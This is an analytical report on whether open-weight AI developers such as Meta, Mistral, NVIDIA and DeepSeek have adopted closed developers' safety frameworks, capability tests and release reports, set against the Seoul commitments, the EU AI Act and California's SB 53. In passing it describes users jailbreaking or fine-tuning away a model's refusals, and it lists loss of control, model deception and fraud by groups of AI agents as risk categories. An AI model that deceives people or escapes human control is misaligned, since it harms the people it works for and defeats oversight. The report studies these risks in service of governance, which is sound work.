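# Have Open-Weight AI Developers Taken Up the Safety Practices of Closed Developers?

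## What would it mean for a safety practice to spread to open-weight developers?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner, and the weights stay on the company's servers. Anthropic offers only closed models. Meta, the French company Mistral and the chipmaker NVIDIA have published weights, and so have the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (earlier called Zhipu), Moonshot and Tencent. OpenAI and Google sell closed models and also publish open-weight ones. "Open-weight" does not imply "open-source", because many of these releases leave out the training data or the full code.

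Since 2023, the leading closed developers have built up a set of safety practices. They publish safety frameworks, test models for dangerous capabilities, issue safety reports at release, and screen prompts and answers with classifiers. Public documents often show whether an open-weight developer has any of these practices (uptake). It is much harder to tell whether it has them because closed developers had them first (transmission), since laws, customers and bad publicity put pressure on all developers at the same time.

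### Why release cannot be undone

A closed developer that discovers a flaw after launch can retrain the model, add a filter, ban an account or switch the service off. An open-weight developer can't do any of this to copies that other people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how users can overcome the safeguards inside an open model. They can jailbreak it, which means finding a way round its refusals, or fine-tune it, which means training it on new examples to change its behaviour. Both are cheap. Fine-tuning can also weaken safety training by accident, and standard tests often miss the change. Licence terms are a poor substitute for technical control. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

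So almost every safety decision about an open model has to come before release. That would matter less if open models were far behind closed ones, but the gap seems to be a matter of months. Özcan and colleagues cite a range of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, from a 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI systems. Epoch AI expected the gap to close rapidly, but later signals were mixed, with DeepSeek catching up and Meta's Llama 4 falling short of expectations. The 2024 range is now out of date and gives the order of magnitude at best.

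CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI rules, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Applying the old range mechanically would put an open-weight equivalent between September 2026 and February 2028, though neither date is a reliable forecast. But a capability that one company keeps behind access controls will at some point appear in an open-weight model without them, and what happens then depends on the practices of whoever publishes the weights. Developers have no common standard for this decision. Özcan and colleagues wrote that, as of July 2025, one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

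### The practices as closed developers have them

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tracks, the capability level at which it must act, and what it will then do. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists nine versions of it in *Published company policies*, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, and five date from 2026. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number, as does an update to the International AI Safety Report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of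 that update, *Second key update* (2025), warns that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders can hardly verify it, so the figure of twelve counts only published documents.

Dangerous capability tests ask whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Mythos is the clearest recent case of a capability that changed a model's release. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them, some for under $50 a run, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release, CSIS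 reports. Testing is harder for open-weight developers because some of their users will strip out the refusals, so a test of the model as shipped can understate what it will do for those users.

The release report is the model card, system card or technical report published with a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, is an early example. The required contents of these reports vary widely, and a 2025 California law illustrates the range. At the low end, a report gives facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. At the high end, it also summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Either kind of report may be called a "model card".

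Safety classifiers are separate models that label prompts or answers as allowed or harmful. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are trained using a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, run between the user and the model on the company's own servers. This practice is the hardest to carry over to open-weight models, because a developer can publish a classifier with its model and run one on its own hosted service, but cannot make anyone who downloads the weights use it.

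### The commitments and laws behind them

On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, had agreed to a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain what the company would do if it reached one. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

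The security commitments in that text cover "unreleased model weights", so they no longer apply once a developer publishes the weights. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a developer that trails by some months could argue that they never applied to it. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, METR still listed six signatories without a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu.

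The European Union turned similar expectations into law. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and harmful manipulation among these risks. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

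A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its signatories, but not Meta, NVIDIA or the five Chinese developers. A company that declines to sign loses a convenient way to prove compliance but still has the same legal duty.

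California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Anthropic has issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law. AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly covers releasing a model's weights.

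The Seoul commitments are not legally binding, but the EU AI Act binds any developer, wherever it is based, that offers a systemic-risk model in the Union. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts making a model available for download as an offer. The Commission presumes systemic risk above 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute and can designate smaller models, with no open-source exemption in either case. (Training compute is commonly approximated as six times the active parameters times the training tokens, so a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.) Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers are therefore bound for any model they offer in the Union above that threshold. SB 53 is much narrower, because its framework requirement applies only to developers with annual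 revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models of that size, all from xAI or OpenAI. The requirement covers only frontier models, so it would not apply to a smaller open model from OpenAI or Google. Where either law requires a practice, a developer's adoption of it is legal compliance and cannot count as transmission.

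It is unclear how much pressure the EU rules put on Chinese developers in practice. The Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, sent to unnamed developers, and another about copyright and training data, sent to more than 30 companies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but describes the 30-odd replies as being about safety. If Mondaq's more detailed account is right, the Chinese recipients may have had to answer only the questions about copyright and training data.

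The Act also leaves a gap where open models are weakest, which is modification after release. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a published model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. The original developer is therefore the only party with a duty to consider that risk, and must do so before release.

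### A moving standard

Whether open-weight developers have caught up with closed ones depends on which year's closed developers they are compared with. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. An open-weight developer that publishes a framework with no unilateral pause in late 2026 leaves out the promise that gave the Seoul text its force. It therefore falls short of what the signatories promised in 2024, but it is roughly level with what the leading developers do today.

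### Four tests for transmission

Tern is a hypothetical European developer of open-weight models. In June 2026 it publishes its first safety framework, with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks worded much like Anthropic's. In July it releases the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, along with a report that both risks were below the thresholds in tests. Tern clearly has the practices, but did it get them from closed developers?

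Timing is the easiest evidence to check and the weakest. A developer can only have taken up a practice from closed developers if they had it first. Tern easily meets this condition, because its framework appeared 33 months after Anthropic's first policy. But the framework also appeared two months before the EU could start issuing fines, so the timing fits a response to EU enforcement equally well. Timing is stronger evidence when uptake closely follows one particular change at a closed developer and no other event that could explain it.

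Another test is whether the two documents share terms, risk categories and thresholds. The comparison has to use the version in force at the time, which for Anthropic means choosing among nine versions. It also has to allow for common sources, since two frameworks may look alike because both companies worked from the Seoul text or the EU code. Tern's two risk categories are both on the Commission's list, so the overlap in subject matter is weak evidence of influence. The borrowed wording is somewhat stronger evidence. Features that no law requires are more useful to look for. A threshold for automated AI research would be better evidence, because the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests of that capability and Help Net Security's list of risks does not include it.

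A practice has depth if it can change a release. Signs of depth are a postponed date, a staged release (a hosted service first, downloadable weights later), hazardous material filtered out of the training data, or weights that the developer never publishes. Suppose Tern fixed its launch date in May, finished testing the day before launch, and tested only the model as shipped. Its framework would then have had little chance of changing the release. But a model that genuinely passes its tests should go out on schedule, so one release without changes is only weak evidence that a practice lacks depth. It matters more whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a problem and early enough for a bad result to stop the release.

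The last test is whether law, customers or incidents would have produced the same practice anyway, and it will be the hardest for most claims of transmission to pass. Tern would probably have adopted the practice anyway. Its model is over the EU threshold, so it had to assess and reduce the risks whatever Anthropic did. A bank that wanted a safety report before signing a contract would have added to the pressure, and for a Chinese developer, China's own rules would be another possible cause. The clearest cases of transmission are developers that took up a practice before they had any duty to, or that did more than their duty required.

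Legal compliance is hard to treat as a separate explanation, because part of the law is closed developers' practice written down. SB 53 records that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS finds that the various rules and the companies' own policies developed together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved in each. A company that obeys such a law is therefore adopting something closed developers did first. But counting that as transmission would make the claim true of nearly everyone and close to meaningless, so a narrower sense that excludes it is more useful. In that sense, as of July 2026, Tern has taken up a framework and a release report, though the uptake is shallow in practice and transmission is unproven. An internal draft from early 2024 that worked through Anthropic's policy clause by clause would change the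 verdict, since no EU duty applied to Tern at that time.

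## Have Western open-weight developers published safety frameworks?

Most large Western open-weight developers have published safety frameworks. METR's December 2025 list includes Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but not Mistral. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also have closed models, so they can apply the frameworks they wrote for those models to their open releases. NVIDIA and Mistral are known mainly for releasing weights, so they would have had to take the idea from outside. Only adoption from outside is much evidence that safety practices spread between developers, since a company doesn't need a competitor's example to apply its own rules to its own products.

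Meta has been both an open-weight and a closed developer. When it published its first framework, in February 2025, its leading models were the open-weight Llama family. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes as a pivot away from open weights. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for the removal of hurdles facing American open models (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). In October it released Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). The 2025 framework may therefore be a case of safety practices spreading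 between firms, but Meta's open releases since April 2026 look more like practices spreading within a single firm.

### Meta's framework, 2025 to 2026

The first version of Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It had three risk levels, each with a default response: releasing the model, withholding it, or stopping its development. The main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning a described route to a catastrophe. Meta still called the document its first iteration in version 1.1, so the approach probably changed little before 2026.

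That standard was lenient toward a developer slightly behind the frontier, which could argue that its model uniquely enabled nothing because existing models could already do the same things. The framework also applied only to models that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so a trailing model might never be covered. This could explain why Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without any public assessment against its own framework, as Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing an assessment, so outsiders could not tell whether the framework had affected the release.

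Meta published version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 7 April 2026. It added a third risk area, loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It also changed the conditions for each level and the responses.

| Risk level | Condition in version 2 | Response in 2025 | Response in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, or deployment "could uniquely enable" one and the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context" | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
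| High | Deployment "could substantially contribute to any threat scenario associated with a catastrophic outcome" | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower | The model "could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario" | "Release" | "Deploy" |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". Version 2 therefore applies sooner, but it requires less. In 2025, Meta's default was to withhold high-risk models. Since April 2026, it may deploy them after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. The framework's change log supports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Meta weakened its pause pledge. I would not call the revision a plain retreat, though, because a rule that applies once a model is a "material factor" can prevent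 more harm than a stricter rule that applies to almost no models, if the safeguards work.

Meta used the new rule within three months. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July, found that the model reached the high threshold before mitigations, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that the mitigations had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It is unclear whether the 2025 version would have stopped this release, since the model might not have rated "high" under the older standard.

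For the cybersecurity rating, for example, Meta starts with simple capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into one weakly defended target. The model gets ten tries at each exercise and needs to succeed only once. If it scores below 75% in every category, it cannot rate above moderate. A model can reach 75% even if it fails most of its tries. If it solves an exercise on 13% of independent tries, it has a 1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

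A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta will not deploy it until harder tests are finished. The high rating stands if, for example, the model completes an attack on a realistic corporate network without triggering standard detection tools, or produces working code that exploits a critical vulnerability in popular software.

Meta gives no comparable number for chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a model could, for instance, help a small group with little skill succeed at complex laboratory work, and it chooses the tests for each model. It uses numbers only to judge the safeguards. In its one "illustrative example", the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of refusals on biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks. A model could give unsafe answers to 60%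 of the attacked prompts and still meet this criterion.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute told Meta to make its thresholds measurable and to set up audits of the framework. The first criticism seems too harsh for cybersecurity, where the 75% screen is about as concrete as company frameworks get, but it is fair for biology. The criticism about audits is fair for the whole framework. Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either of them can then approve deployment. An internal team reviews the process and outside experts take part "where appropriate", but nobody outside the company can block a release.

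### Publishing weights compared with hosting

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that the same standards apply to open, API and closed deployments. The risk levels are the same for all three, but the testing differs. For a hosted model, Meta assumes an attacker who can only send prompts. For open weights, it also assumes an attacker who can retrain the model, so Meta promises to train the model in the dangerous domain itself and estimate the most the model could do.

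Meta also has to update its published report when a hosted model becomes downloadable. For example, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that deploying the model "within Meta AI" carried acceptable risk. That finding would not automatically apply to a downloadable version.

The framework is hardest to apply to a model rated high-risk for biology, because once Meta publishes the weights, it can rely only on the safeguards trained into them. The framework requires safeguards to withstand attacks that are "realistic given the deployment strategy", and for open weights those include further training. Since retraining removes refusals cheaply, a strict reading would rule out nearly every high-risk open release, making "Deploy with mitigations" close to the old "Do not release". If Meta instead treated the BioTIER figures as the passing standard, it could publish a model whose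 refusals users could remove soon afterwards. Meta could defend either reading, because Version 2 sets no numerical threshold for refusals after fine-tuning.

A model's risk rating can depend on whether Meta plans to host it or publish its weights. One route to a "critical" rating requires that the risk cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context. If a model would uniquely enable a biological attack, but Meta could keep it safe behind an API with strict controls, it might be critical only if Meta planned to publish the weights.

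A stricter approach would be to lower the thresholds themselves for open models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that pre-release triggers should be more conservative for open weights because developers lose control over deployment. They also observe that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Testing harder against the same threshold would have some of the same effect, but Meta's tests account for the "tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem", while published weights remain available when better tools arrive. A lower threshold would leave some margin for those tools.

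### Open releases from firms with closed models

*Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, covers all three risk areas and rates the chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Meta's framework probably didn't require this assessment. It applies to models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones, to models at least as advanced as one Meta has already judged dangerous, and to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. By the usual approximation, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, and about 56 trillion to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

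Meta seems to have used its framework on an open model that neither the framework nor the legal compute thresholds clearly covered. This is consistent with safety practices spreading within a firm, though giving a small model a low rating places little burden on the firm.

Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October 2026, is a better test. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model received extra safety training because its weights are open, and that it met the release thresholds of a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Given the new name, version 2 may no longer be in force, so it is safest to treat its thresholds as Meta's position in April 2026.

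The announcement does not report the model's risk level before mitigations or whether the extra training survived fine-tuning. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results. Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon", but will be unable to recall the weights by the time the report appears.

OpenAI had applied its framework to an open release more than a year earlier. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) compared deliberately misused versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model with closed models, using the "High" capability level from the company's Preparedness Framework as a reference point. OpenAI kept its existing threshold for closed models and adapted the test to open weights.

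There is less evidence that Google and Microsoft apply safety frameworks to their open models. Both have published frameworks and signed the EU code, but a framework written for a company's most capable models may not cover a smaller open one. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to its Frontier Safety Framework, though none of those additions is specific to published weights. Google and Microsoft could therefore use their frameworks to cover their open models in the same way as OpenAI, but it is unclear how consistently they do so.

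### Mistral and NVIDIA

Among the Western developers, Mistral most clearly lacks a safety framework. It missed the Seoul deadline, which was the Paris summit in February 2025. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found only a framework for moderating inputs, without further capability testing, and that December METR's list still included no framework from Mistral. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, told the company to publish "a full safety framework and governance structure".

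Mistral may still have an unpublished framework. It signed the EU code, whose safety chapter commits signatories with a systemic-risk model to write a framework and give the AI Office access to it. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a company could comply without publishing anything. Mistral had to write a framework only if it offers a model that counts as a systemic risk.

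The index does not settle whether Mistral had a framework. It states that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published one and doesn't say the same of Mistral, but it advises all four to publish a full one, so I wouldn't read much into the difference. The evidence supports the conclusion that Mistral had no full public framework in mid-2026, though it could have filed one privately with the AI Office.

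The index also lacks Mistral's own account, because the company did not return the Future of Life Institute's survey, which had nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Mistral could argue that the Seoul text covers only frontier models, but Meta published a framework with the same limit, so a company without such a model could still write one. The institute suggests a different reason, criticising Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying frontier risk. If that is right, Mistral knew what other companies were doing and was not persuaded to do the same.

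NVIDIA did publish a framework. Because it is known for open weights rather than closed models, its framework may be an example of safety practices spreading from one firm to another. But NVIDIA is an unusual case. It makes most of its money from chips, so a framework that delayed a model launch would probably cost it less than it would cost Mistral. Being on METR's list does not show that NVIDIA's framework has ever changed a release.

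### What the dates show

| Date | Framework or assessment | Nearby commitment or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Meta's first framework | Seoul deadline, at the Paris summit one week later |
| 5 August 2025 | OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss | EU duties began on 2 August 2025 |
| By December 2025 | NVIDIA's framework on METR's list | SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| 7 April 2026 | Meta's version 2 | SB 53 three months earlier; EU fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
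| June 2026 | No full public framework from Mistral | Seoul deadline 16 months earlier |

Some of these matches in timing mean little. OpenAI's assessment came three days after the EU duties began, but the company already had the framework and an obvious reason to apply it to a new open model. The date given for NVIDIA is that of a list, so NVIDIA may have published earlier.

Meta's first framework is the best evidence that safety practices spread between firms. Neither the EU duties nor SB 53 applied yet, Meta's leading models were open, and closed developers already had such documents. The one-week gap between the framework's publication and the Seoul deadline strongly suggests that the deadline determined the timing. It doesn't show whether Meta found the practice convincing or just wanted to keep a public promise. The promise alone wasn't enough, however, because Mistral had made the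 same one and didn't publish a framework by the deadline.

Version 2 looks more like preparation for the law. It uses the same figure of 10^26 operations as SB 53, and loss of control is on the EU's list of systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute links the update to legal deadlines. But Epoch AI's May 2026 count included no Meta model above SB 53's threshold, so the timing does not prove that the law's requirements applied to Meta when it published Version 2.

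The deadlines also don't explain why Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Anthropic had walked back its pause commitment in February 2026, about six weeks before Meta's revision, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also walked back commitments. Meta may have followed them, or all four may have responded to the same competition. If Meta did follow them, part of what spread from the closed developers in 2026 was a weaker version of the practice.

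## Have Chinese open-weight developers published safety frameworks?

None of the five large Chinese open-weight developers appears to have had a public safety framework before 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a twelve-page summary of one. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had promised a framework in May 2024, and by the end of that year DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had signed a Chinese set of commitments that resembled the Seoul text. People disagree about whether the companies kept their commitments, partly because the Seoul and Chinese texts commit signatories to different things.

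### The promises of 2024

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. By signing, Zhipu committed to publishing a safety framework by February 2025.

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, published its own AI Safety Commitments with seventeen signatories. Sixteen had not made such commitments before, so the one that had also signed the Seoul commitments was presumably Zhipu. Some of the wording is identical to Seoul's, which Singer sees as good reason to believe that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one.

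The two texts agree most closely on testing and disclosure. In both, companies promise to red-team their models, or deliberately attack them to find severe threats. They also promise to be open with governments and the public about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures responsible for security. Both also call for more research on the risks and for using frontier models on global problems.

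The Chinese text covers security more broadly, with fuller requirements for data and critical infrastructure, while the Seoul text has a provision on companies protecting unreleased weights. The Chinese text also includes a line on appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, an obvious addition for a group that includes DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Singer describes red lines, the thresholds at which the Seoul signatories promised to act, as the core of the Seoul text and its main difference from the Chinese one. He suggests that they may have looked too restrictive to the Chinese government, which wanted AI to lift the economy and was still worried about the effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

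A company could apparently keep all its AIIA promises without writing a safety framework. If the alliance did work from the Seoul text, it kept the commitments on testing and disclosure but left out the one that could stop a release. The pledge may still matter more than a voluntary pledge would in other countries, because recommendations from AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

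### Thresholds from a state-backed laboratory

The first detailed Chinese thresholds came from a research institute. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Its red lines are outcomes that nobody should accept, and its yellow lines are concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. Under the framework, how close a model is to either line depends on where the developer deploys it, who might misuse it, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible.

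Suppose a model can troubleshoot failed attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen. If only vetted laboratories can use the model, through a monitored service, that ability may not fit any plausible threat scenario. If the developer publishes the weights, the same ability does fit one, because a group that wants a weapon could use the model with no filter to block its requests.

The result puts the model in one of three zones:

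- A green model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring.
- A yellow model needs stronger mitigations and controlled deployment.
- A red model requires the developer to suspend development, deployment or both until the risk comes down.

"Controlled deployment" is hard to reconcile with letting anyone download a model's weights. On a literal reading, a developer could offer a model rated yellow through a hosted service but should keep its weights private.

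The two organisations also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models. All of them were in the green and yellow zones, and none crossed even the yellow line for offensive cyber capability or uncontrolled AI research. Those results are from mid-2025, well before a model like Mythos existed, so they don't show how risky the models of late 2026 are. The laboratory has continued the work. On AI45Lab, its website for the project, it lists an updated F1.5 report, recommends periodic re-evaluation, and includes fraud by groups of AI agents among the risks.

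The evidence of borrowing is fairly direct. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that the laboratory ran its tests on Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. It also cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who saw the laboratory moving closer to American and British work in the risks it studied and its methods. But Inspect comes from a government body, so this is only partly a case of learning from closed developers.

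The framework required nothing of DeepSeek, Alibaba or anyone else who sells AI models. In late 2025, METR's list of published company frameworks had twelve entries, none from mainland China.

### The dispute over whether the signatories kept their word

In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. A reader commented beneath the article that it was "highly misleading", saying that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025, seven months after signing, how they had carried out their commitments.

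The article's claim and the reader's claim could both be right, because they concern different commitments. The article's claim is about the Seoul commitments, which cover Zhipu and any Chinese companies among the four later signatories. For Zhipu, the claim holds on the main point, since METR still listed it as lacking a framework that December. The reader's claim is about the AIIA commitments, which don't seem to require a framework, so DeepSeek could have kept every promise it made in 2024 without having one.

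It is harder to judge how well the companies kept the AIIA promises. The disclosures are the companies' own accounts, and the reader gives no details of what any company disclosed. It links only to the website of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that announced the commitments. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no full public framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so it cannot have counted anything in the disclosures as one.

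A smaller disagreement concerns the World AI Conference in Shanghai, also in July 2025. Elmgren and colleagues describe a second, slightly expanded round of commitments there, with more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks, and found DeepSeek's absence notable. The reader says this was only a work plan for future tasks, which no company had signed yet. If so, DeepSeek's absence means nothing. Neither side lists any signatories, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

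A company may also test its models without disclosing the tests. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* cited a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had internally evaluated its models for frontier risks. DIGITIMES cited experts who said that Beijing watches AI threats closely and that Chinese companies stay discreet to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk assessments to support fundraising and transparency.

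That claim comes from one unnamed source, and DeepSeek's next big release did not confirm it. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the system card for DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek described as only slightly behind the best American models. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results. If so, part of the policy it published a year later describes something it was already doing.

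### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek's document summarizes an internal policy. 程 (2026) describes it in the most detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights, which it says speed up research, let outsiders inspect models, and reduce dependence on any single point of failure. It then sets conditions under which it would not publish a model's weights.

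The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation here means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale through persuasion or deception. DeepSeek assesses the release of weights separately from access through its website or API.

In each area, DeepSeek first evaluates what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, uses deception as an example, distinguishing a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is useful for a hosted model but less reassuring for open weights, because a user can retrain the model and change its inclinations.

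DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk area, by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight reference model | Passing the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight reference model, but below the frontier reference models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and explicit approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
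| L3 | At or above the frontier reference models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally |

刘 describes the frontier reference models as those that companies offer only through controlled channels. A model can be rated L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, but developers release its weights as a whole, so a single L3 rating should be enough to hold up the release.

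The L2 tier probably matters most in practice. A company that trails the closed frontier by some months will seldom reach L3, but DeepSeek competes to have the best open-weight model. Meta's first framework might not have covered such a model.

A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on how a model ranks against others. Suppose the strongest open-weight model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and the frontier models solve 80%. A new DeepSeek model that solves 65% would be at L2. If a competitor releases the weights of a model that solves 70% before DeepSeek publishes its own, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, even though its capabilities haven't changed.

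The rationale for this is that DeepSeek's release adds little marginal risk if attackers can already download something better. But if several developers reason this way, each can publish a model slightly stronger than the last, and the total risk keeps growing even though no single release seems to add much. DeepSeek seems to have considered this problem, because its risk estimates must record a release's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. It is unclear whether a high cumulative figure could lift a model out of L1.

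In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek has to judge the harm itself. It combines the test results with a model of how the harm would come about, and estimates the likelihood and severity of each identified hazard, along with the uncertainty and its sources. The margin of safety is the distance between the red line and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation. For L3 weights, DeepSeek must be able to show such a margin, but only in its own records. 程 names how to quantify the margin as one of the policy's real tests. An outsider could learn that DeepSeek had found a margin without learning how wide it was or where the red line was.

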